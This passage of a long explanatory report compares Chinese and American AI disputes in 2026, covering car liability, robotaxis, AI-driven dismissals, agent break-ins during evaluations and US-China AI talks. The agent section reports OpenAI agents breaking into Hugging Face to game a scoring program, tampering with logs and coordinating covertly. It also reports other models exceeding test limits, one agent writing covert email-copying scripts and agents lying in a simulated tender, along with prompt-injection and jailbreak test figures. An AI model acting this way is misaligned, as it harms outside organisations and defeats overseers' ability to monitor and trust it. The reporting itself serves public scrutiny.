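The Supreme People's Court's Opinions of September 2026 might narrow that difference. They treat a car, unlike a chatbot, as a product, so a victim does not have to prove carelessness. Article 11 adds three rules on automated driving (Mondaq, 2026). If a defect and a driver's mistake together cause an injury, the victim can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Consumers can claim when a company exaggerates how automated a car is. A judge may order carmakers and others who control the data to produce the records of what the system did.

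The rule on shared fault would fit the Tongling crash, in which the driver swerved after what the investor describes as a late warning from the system. Under the Civil Code article the court cites, each wrongdoer pays according to its share of the fault, much as the Florida jury divided the blame.

An earlier Chinese case shows how hard it can be to win a claim against the carmaker. In 2023 the Taizhou Intermediate People's Court heard a claim from a driver whose emergency brake had not prevented a collision. The court held that the brake's inability to detect vehicles from the side was a limit of the technology that the manual disclosed, not an unreasonable danger. The driver had also kept accelerating, which overrode the brake. Tesla argued almost the same thing about McGee, but the jury still gave the company a third of the blame. Under the Opinions, a Chinese carmaker could argue this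 way, because judges are to consider whether it explained the product's limits truthfully and met national standards.

The power to order a company to hand over data is the larger change. The students' relatives could now ask a judge to make Xiaomi produce the full log, but only after suing. The judge would decide how much to demand, and Article 11 does not require the court to publish what it receives.

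### The Wuhan taxi drivers

Baidu, the search company that lost to the Nanjing lawyer, also runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go. Its largest early fleet was in Wuhan, a city of 13.7 million people in central China. In July 2024 more than 500 of its cars were operating there, and local taxi drivers petitioned the city's transport authority to limit the service, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers as service gains popularity* (2024).

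Drivers could not compete with Apollo Go on price. A Yicai reporter paid 5.1 yuan for a discounted 12-kilometre ride that would have cost 29 yuan in an ordinary taxi (*Baidu's robotaxi app Apollo Go gathers steam with discounts despite complaints*). Residents complained about traffic jams and called the cars "silly radishes", a pun on the service's Chinese name. NBC New York (2024) reported that Apollo Go was among the ten most popular hashtags on Weibo on 10 July. Wang Guoqiang, a 63-year-old driver, told Reuters that ride-hailing was work for the lowest class and asked what people would have left to do without it (*China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace*).

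The robotaxis had probably not yet taken much of the drivers' income. Wuhan had an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers, or nearly 50 for every driverless car, according to Fortune (2024). In one group of 159 taxis, four had quit since April because of falling income, according to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. Taxi drivers faced more immediate competition from ride-hailing drivers. China had over 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers by May 2024, twice as many as in 2021. The taxi drivers therefore had more reason to worry about robotaxis over the next few years than to blame Baidu for their recent losses.

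Samm Sacks writes that protests by Wuhan's drivers caught the attention of China's leaders, and cites them as an example of the Party responding to public pressure because it needs to keep its authority. Reports from that July describe a petition, letters and online complaints more than demonstrations. The visible response was modest. Officials did not close the service, and other cities, including Changsha and Jinan, announced plans for their own tests, according to Sixth Tone (2024). Investors saw the publicity as good news, and Baidu's shares had their best day in more than a year.

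Apollo Go returned to the news over safety on 31 March 2026, when many of its cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads. The police attributed this to a system fault. Everyone on the road could see the stopped taxis, whereas a chatbot's failure usually appears only on one user's screen. The comment period on a proposed mandatory national standard for such cars closed on 13 April. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) called the existing regulation fragmented and cited an estimate of 500,000 robotaxis on Chinese roads by 2030. The proposed standard deals with safe driving and would not protect taxi drivers' incomes.

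### Workers replaced by software

Chinese courts and arbitrators have given dismissed workers more than the taxi drivers got. In Hangzhou, a man the court identified as Zhou checked the output of his company's language model. The company said AI had reduced the need for his work and offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. When he refused, the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

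Zhou wanted more and went to labour arbitration, which a Chinese worker must normally try before suing. The panel found the dismissal unlawful. The company then went to a district court and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, and lost in both. The judges ordered it to pay more than 260,000 yuan (about $38,000) in compensation, eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* reported.

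The dispute was about Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Standard examples include relocations and mergers. According to WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, the Hangzhou court said that the company's reasons did not amount to downsizing or business difficulties, and that continuing the contract had not become impossible.

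Arbitrators in Beijing had reached the same result for Liu, who collected map data by hand. His employer abolished his department when it turned to AI and dismissed him in late 2024 under the same article. He claimed unlawful dismissal and won (Taylor Wessing, 2026). As summarised in Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers* (2026), the employer's adoption of AI was a deliberate choice, not an unforeseeable event. In December 2025 the city's labour authorities published the case among their typical cases of the year.

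The Beijing reasoning is likely to last longer because it depends on whether the company chose to buy the software, regardless of how good the software is. Shi Guoqiang, a judge, said of the Hangzhou case that he did not think AI could yet substantially replace human workers, an argument that better software could weaken.

Neither ruling stops a company from automating. It can retrain people, move them to a reasonable post or negotiate a departure, and the law on large layoffs still applies to a business in real difficulty. But the rulings make it more expensive to dismiss workers because of automation. A lawful dismissal under Article 40(3) costs roughly a month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful one costs twice that. A worker with ten years' service on 10,000 yuan a month would get 200,000 yuan instead of 100,000. Chinese judgments do not bind other courts as American precedents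 do, so an employer elsewhere could still try the same defence.

The Hangzhou court publicised its ruling just before the May Day holiday, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported it in English. The central government was pressing companies to adopt AI at the time. The ruling protected one worker without forbidding the technology, so officials could use it to reassure employees while doing little to weaken that policy.

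In the United States, Zhou would probably have had no case. In every state except Montana, employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that the law does not specifically forbid, and it does not forbid replacing them with software. Federal law does not require severance pay either. Companies with at least 100 employees must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and owe back pay if they do not. Workers could sue for discrimination if the company singled out older people or women for dismissal, and union members may have protection in their contract.

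Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to say on layoff notices whether automation played a part, but the answer gives workers no legal claim. Americans who lose their jobs to AI can talk to a reporter but usually have no complaint to file. Disputes over such job losses are better documented in China because Chinese law gives dismissed workers grounds to sue.

### What the disputes have in common

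In each dispute, people could point to a loss that needed no technical explanation, such as a burnt-out car, lower pay or a dismissal letter. Strangers could also see the cause or had experienced something similar. Thousands of drivers shared the Wuhan complaint, whereas a teenager may talk to a chatbot for months without anyone else seeing the conversations.

The complaints also fitted the Party's existing aims of safe roads, stable employment and calm cities, and each accused a company, not an official. People could already turn to the traffic police, the city transport authority and the labour arbitration panels. The cases became public in different ways. Relatives and social media users forced public attention onto the SU7 crash, while the taxi drivers drew attention by petitioning. The authorities chose to publish the dismissal cases, and outsiders cannot tell how many similar claims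 failed or were settled privately.

Officials in the two countries would file these disputes under different headings.

| Dispute | In Chinese policy language | In American policy language |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance crashes | Both vehicle safety and AI: the Supreme People's Court covers them in its AI Opinions | Vehicle safety and product liability |
| Robotaxis and drivers' incomes | Transport, employment and social stability | Transport and labour policy |
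| Dismissal because of AI | Labour law, though TC260's AI safety framework lists effects on employment as a risk | Labour policy, with no specific right |

Of the three disputes, only the car crashes come close to counting as "AI safety" in both countries, and even they fall outside the American frontier laws, which deal with catastrophes and the largest models. The Chinese word *anquan* applies more easily to all three, but the tests required for filing a chatbot in China would not have covered any of them.

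The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses a wider category in its AI incident monitor. Its entries *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 AI-Driven Crash in China* (2025) and *Chinese Court Rules AI-Driven Dismissal Unlawful* (2026) list the crash and Zhou's dismissal as AI incidents. Software generates the monitor's explanations, and the OECD does not present them as its official view. By the monitor's measure, China has more public AI disputes than a search for "AI safety" would find.

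## The 2026 AI agent break-ins and the argument over open-weight models

During tests in 2026, AI agents from three American companies broke into other companies' computers. Usually only the developer and the victim are in a position to notice such a break-in, and either may miss it, whereas anyone on the road could see Wuhan's robotaxis stop. The victim raised the alarm in the first case to become public, but in others the developer had to tell victims who had noticed nothing.

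### How the Hugging Face break-in came out

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had entered part of its systems, reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents had run the attack from start to finish, but the company did not know whose model the agents used. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

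The agents were OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, staff found evidence against their own agents on 20 July, and the company admitted responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That account leaves out that Hugging Face had published its statement three days before OpenAI's alarm.

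The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that make its public products refuse such work, to measure the models' full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. In July OpenAI said the models had gone to Hugging Face to find the answers.

On 26 August two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, gave a different explanation after studying about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI supplied. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers. Some of them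 altered the records of what they had done.

That correction could matter legally, because the state laws on frontier models require companies to report some kinds of deception by a model. If METR and Redwood are right, OpenAI may have owed California a report. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were deceiving a scoring program, or that the deception did not raise the risk of a catastrophe.

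OpenAI's report came out the same day and acknowledged missed warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team had seen an agent using the message board about a month before a security tool flagged it on 27 June, and the staff on call then decided the test could continue. On 19 July, after Hugging Face had published its statement, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

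### Disclosures by other companies and by outsiders

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. A misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no connection.

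Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It continued even after its written reasoning identified the target as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That description is fair for the third case but generous for the first. The company also warned against concluding from three incidents that newer models behave better. The two organisations it had reached had not detected the activity, so the public would probably never have heard of those break-ins if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

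In early August Meta confirmed that one of its models had also hacked into another company's systems during testing. The British government's AI Security Institute then published results for seven models. According to Xinhua's *News Analysis* (2026), it counted 19 actions that clearly exceeded the limits of its tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some filters, and it found no real-world harm. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed two more escapes on the same day.

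Company disclosures were incomplete. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their findings suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and cut off access without telling the public. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking Sam Altman to list every such site and say whether OpenAI had withheld information from the investigators.

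On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of colleagues in Congress in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) said on 2 September that both companies had fallen short, and that OpenAI had not released its logs. News of an inquiry by Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who had held the hearing on chatbots in 2025, followed on 10 September. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", objected to the deletions in its report and set a deadline of 1 October for answers to 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

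A company does not have to answer a senator's letter, but Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, in August, and California's attorney general sued in November. That month OpenAI also disclosed a case that had harmed nobody outside the company. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had not run them, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. OpenAI was uncertain why.

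### The American argument about slowing down

The break-ins strengthened an older demand that companies build powerful AI more slowly. Employees of AI companies argued for this in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Altman promised to match that commitment and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

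Supporters of a slowdown could point to OpenAI's findings that its monitoring had failed for weeks and that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for break-ins when their proper tools did not work. A company that keeps training while it looks for such faults risks strengthening them. Opponents doubted that a general slowdown was necessary. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied this on 15 September, citing Meta's decision to delay one of its models as evidence that companies could act individually.

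OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in August, and by 25 September it had paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked the second pause to agents that had probed American government websites, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

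Companies have still been selective about when to pause. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after its report on Hugging Face, and acknowledged that the new model was "less monitorable". Blumenthal asked why it had released such a model so soon. Hindustan Times wrote that AI companies routinely call for a slowdown but never seem to follow through. The shelved release shows this is too harsh, but OpenAI alone decided how long the pauses would last and what would end them.

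President Trump rejected any general slowdown. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. He and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord the same day.

The main difficulty with Amodei's proposal is that it depends on rivals slowing down too. A laboratory that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and American laboratories that slow down together could lose them to Chinese ones. This worry had become more concrete in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that beat Anthropic's best on one popular coding ranking. A slowdown would therefore be much easier to defend in Washington if China also agreed to slow down.

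### The Chinese response

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, four days before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. He devoted one of the four parts of his speech to safety. He asked countries to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (quoted in Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). He also told his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business.

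China's government did not think that keeping AI under human control required slower development. It dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and regarded calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). This suspicion had a reasonable basis, because a pause beginning in autumn 2026 would have preserved the American lead in frontier AI, and Washington was already limiting China's access to advanced chips. But the people who called for a slowdown wanted it to apply to their own companies first, which would have been a poor way to hold China back.

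In August the state news agency Xinhua also asked whether commercial interests might explain why American companies were publishing their models' escapes one after another. It quoted Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London as saying that OpenAI's warning about its model's cyber capabilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it." Some boasting is likely, but advertising does not explain the sequence of events, in which the victim published first and the disclosures brought OpenAI a subpoena, a Senate inquiry and a lawsuit.

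Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a different reason for the calmer mood in China. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and said developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks, though he also acknowledged the need for balance. His description of the capability gap is plausible, but companies that took it as advice would reach the danger before preparing for it.

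The New York Times reported in August 2026 that people in China have generally seen AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks, while the hacking incidents had increased anxiety in the United States, according to the summary in Business Report's *The US and China diverge*. The Times also found that Chinese universities, government laboratories and companies were doing more research on what advanced models and agents can do, in addition to the older concern with what they say.

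Two scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy criticized Washington more than the technology. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, accepted that advanced models pose real dangers in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical security. But she argued that American safety terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" had also become tools of industrial policy. She cited Anthropic's decision to give only selected institutions access to Mythos at first, and thought that such decisions depended more on geopolitical camps than on safety records.

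Dong's example weakens her case. China's own state security minister named Mythos as a cyberattack threat in September, and a government that sees a model as a weapon can hardly object when its maker restricts access to it. Her proposal is better. She wants independent testers to run evaluations that others can repeat, and records of an agent's actions that nobody can alter unnoticed. Few American researchers would disagree after the Hugging Face agents tampered with their own logs.

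### Agents and incidents inside China

Chinese officials first faced the problem of AI agents as a consumer craze. OpenClaw, a free program that lets a model operate a user's computer and accounts, spread across China in March 2026. Millions of people connected it to Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen, and every major technology company launched its own version within days, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

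The industry ministry had warned in February that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. Bloomberg reported in March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, had received notices against installing it on office devices. The Ministry of State Security's popular guide reflected the same concern. These warnings were mostly about people installing an agent and giving it too much access. The May policy on agents and the mandatory standard now being drafted go further, but neither is aimed at laboratory tests, where the American incidents happened.

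No Chinese developer is known to have disclosed a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry for an article in late September. It found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents, many of them Chinese and all running on Chinese models, deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. In one, agents running on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models lied about their abilities to win a simulated business tender, then did so again when told to retry. But there was no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*.

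The closest thing to a disclosure by a Chinese company came before any of the American ones. In a research paper that drew attention in March, a team affiliated with Alibaba described an agent called ROME that had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission during training, which set off internal security alarms. The agent had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The team wrote that the behaviour arose without instruction and outside the limits of the test environment, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Whether this counts as an escape depends on the definition, because ROME connected to an outside computer but the team did not describe a break-in at another organisation.

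A more widely reported case turned out to be weaker. On 6 August Frontier Security, an American start-up, announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in the start-up's test environment and fetched the answers from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Wired and Reuters reported it the same day. Two days later Frontier Security acknowledged that it had left GitHub on the list of sites the model could visit, according to *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?* in AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. K3 cheated on the test by reading a public page, but it attacked nobody. In October The Korea Times was still citing the case as evidence that Chinese models can escape containment.

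The best-documented Chinese case came that autumn. An informal group of researchers called Swarmchasers, most of whom had met at a San Francisco hackathon, traced a fleet of agents to Tencent's cloud platform. The agents were trying to find out which entrance most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. Thorbecke reported in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* that they tried to get around the protections of Amap, Alibaba's map service, and probed protected systems. The researchers found no evidence that the agents had entered private systems. Tencent confirmed in a post on X, which the Chinese authorities block, that the activity came from its evaluations of other companies' models.

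| Incident | Who made it public | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI | Internal data and credentials taken |
| Claude models in three organisations | Anthropic, after searching its own records | Credentials taken, a database opened |
| OpenAI agents on a German website | Outside researchers | Abandoned site taken over for messages |
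| ROME, the Alibaba-affiliated agent | The team's own paper | None known |
| Kimi K3 on GitHub | American testers, who later corrected their account | None |
| Agents on Tencent's cloud | Outside researchers, then Tencent | Amap's protections probed |

Only one of the three Chinese cases began with a Chinese disclosure. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had an incident like OpenAI's, because companies might not report one publicly. Chinese companies also face less scrutiny and have fewer employees speaking out. Government researchers at CAICT said their tests had reproduced attacks on real systems, much as the British institute did, but outsiders still cannot tell whether Chinese companies have had serious break-ins and kept them quiet.

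### The American tests of DeepSeek

The Hugging Face case also became part of a separate dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while the strongest American models are available only through their makers' servers.

CAISI, the federal testing centre, made the first detailed American case against the Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 sets of tasks. The American models did better on most of them, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity.

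The figures that politicians quote come from the security tests. In one, the testers planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole login details. In another test, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also made four times as many statements that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading and favourable to the Chinese Communist Party.

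Of these results, the 94% figure matters least for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. The figure for hijacked agents matters most, since it concerns users who have done nothing wrong. But a business cannot tell from a ratio of 12 to one how often an attack would succeed, and the models are now old. The count of Party narratives mirrors the political questions in China's filing tests, except that American officials treat repeating those narratives as a defect and Chinese officials treat it as compliance.

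Remler cites the 12-to-one result as evidence of a concrete threat, and complains that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them late. He wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release. He also argues that Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, so the largest risks come from the state behind the models. That argument applies to a model that sends its users' data to China, but it is harder to apply to an open-weight model that an American company runs on its own computers.

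### Kimi K3, copying and sanctions

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. According to The Wire China, within a day it passed Anthropic's Fable 5 to lead a widely watched ranking of AI models on building the visible parts of websites, the first Chinese model to do so. Hugging Face published its statement on the day of the release, and Xi praised open source the next day.

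In Washington, the release of K3 revived an accusation of copying through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but American laboratories forbid competitors to do it with theirs. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those allegations are specific, but they came five months before K3 and cannot establish how much of its ability Moonshot copied. Moonshot also had to do work that distillation does not explain, such as training a model of that size.

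Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, then floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", Xiao writes, and Semafor reported that Beijing had vowed to retaliate. The charge of double standards has some basis, because American developers trained their own models on millions of books and web pages without asking. But that would not excuse a company for opening thousands of accounts under false pretences and breaking rules it had agreed to.

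Sanctions could stop American companies from paying Moonshot for access to its servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A bank in Ohio that runs K3 on its own machines would still have any weaknesses in the model, and it would receive fewer fixes from Moonshot. Samm Sacks, the New America fellow, told Semafor that safety depends more on who owns and operates the server than on the nationality of the model's maker.

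Her argument addresses the fear that data will flow to China, but not the fear of hijacking, because a model that obeys planted instructions will do so on any server. It also doesn't address behaviour that a developer might have trained in deliberately. Testers can question a downloaded model as often as they like, but they cannot read its weights the way a programmer reads source code, and developers seldom publish the training data. According to AI Under Heaven, Chinese state media have begun to say "open weights" instead of "open source", a more accurate term.

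Some Chinese organizations are also suspicious of American AI. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned the product internally.

### Do published weights help attackers or defenders?

Hugging Face's response to the attack gave the Chinese case for openness its best example. Its staff first tried to analyse the intruder's commands with leading models available over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days, and Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

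Chinese commentators have overstated what this example shows. Xiao writes that an open-source Chinese model helped contain the OpenAI agents, but Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 for the forensic analysis. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on models that companies host for others. The experience supports the narrower claim that a defender should have a capable model it can run itself.

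The best American reply is to accept that claim and point out that attackers can also run GLM-5.2, without filters and without anyone watching. When Hugging Face published its statement, it thought the intruder might well have used an open-weight model. A company that hosts its own model can suspend an abusive customer, search its records and repair a fault for everyone at once, none of which the publisher of open weights can do. Defenders blocked by a filter could apply for special access, which OpenAI gave Hugging Face after the attack.

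Supporters of openness can answer that this access came too late and from the company whose agents had broken in. A small firm, or one in a country that the US government distrusts, might not get it. Dong's complaint about selective access is strongest here. They can also point out that closed weights did not prevent the worst known break-in of 2026, which came from models that OpenAI had either never released or kept behind its own controls.

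That last point shows that secrecy does not guarantee safety, but it does not show that publication is safe. OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and locked away the research model that had led the attack. If a company had already published the weights of a model with the same abilities, nobody could have locked that model away. The benefit of openness depends on how dangerous the model is. Publishing models at the level of GLM-5.2 helps defenders and gives attackers little that they could not find elsewhere. If a model can break into well-defended companies on its own, attackers with a few weeks' head start could do great damage before defenders had learned to use it.

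Some people in China share this worry. The Wire China reported that openness had suited both the industry and the government so far, but that limits might now be necessary. Xi paired his praise for open source with a call to "prevent abuses and malicious use", and the chair's statement at the conference warned about terrorists and criminal networks. Version 2.0 of the Governance Framework had already put more emphasis on the abuse of open-source models. None of these texts specifies when a company should withhold a model's weights.

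The American position is also less consistent than the threat of sanctions suggests. Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, partly so that the world would not rely on Chinese ones. An American open-weight model is just as available to criminals as a Chinese one, and just as hard to recall. If misuse were Washington's main concern, it would set the same limit on dangerous abilities for every publisher. CAISI's tests could help define that limit, since they measure what a model does regardless of who made it.

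## What the two governments asked for in their AI talks, 2024 to 2026

China and the United States first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents discussed the subject at three summits in 2026. Each government gave its own account of these meetings, and the differences are good evidence of their priorities, because officials wrote the accounts knowing that the other side would check them.

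### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The only session during Biden's presidency took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

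The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (2026). Some Americans complained privately that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials to the meeting, and that the two sides hardly discussed the risks of frontier models.

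Biden and Xi reached a firmer result in Lima that November. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, as the state broadcaster CCTV recalled in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The promise required little of either government, since neither had announced a plan to let software launch a missile, and it included no inspections. But both governments published it in almost the same words.

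The same month, the United States hosted a meeting of friendly countries' safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. The Geneva dialogue did not have a second session. After Trump took office in January 2025, the two governments argued mainly about chips.

### Beijing, May 2026

Alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos was probably the main reason the talks restarted. On 24 April 2026 a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the two sides were considering regular conversations about models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. On 7 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he had no information about this.

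Geopolitechs gives two reasons why Washington might want China to take part in AI talks. If American companies restricted access to their most dangerous models and Chinese companies did not, criminals could get the same abilities from Chinese models. And if the US government began reviewing models before release, American companies would slow down while Chinese ones caught up.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks during the summit fit the first reason. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep the models away from non-state actors. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments, and said the two countries should work together on both the development and the governance of AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote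 AI governance*. Guo's published remarks did not mention Bessent's aim of controlling who could get the technology, and China would have had little reason to emphasise it while its companies were giving away their models' weights.

### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September in New York, Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of economic policy, prepared for the next summit. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue was now established and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing Daily reported that on 24 September a New York Times reporter was still asking the foreign ministry to confirm that China had agreed to an emergency line.

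According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described that week's talks as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This label shows that responsibility for the AI talks had moved from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva to the officials who also negotiated tariffs.

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, and He were among the Chinese officials present. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, jointly prevent the malicious use of AI, and keep the technology under human control. In the same account, Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. But according to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, Trump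 told reporters that China wanted to stop America's progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI.

The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which CNA quoted in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. CCTV published the Chinese text, a list of eight outcomes, in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

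| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Topic | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement on the list |

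The two governments agreed on almost everything except what to call artificial intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that Trump had written on social media that Xi "seemed to like" his term. Asked about this on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Xinhua. The reply neither contradicted Trump nor adopted his term, and Chinese officials continued to say "artificial intelligence".

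Different uses of the word "superintelligence" could cause confusion later. Researchers usually reserve it for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and the Chinese report on frontier risks from that September used it in a similar sense. Trump uses it for all AI, and on 29 September he ordered the US government to do the same. An American official who reports an "SI incident" may therefore mean a fault in an ordinary chatbot.

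### What the incident channel lacks

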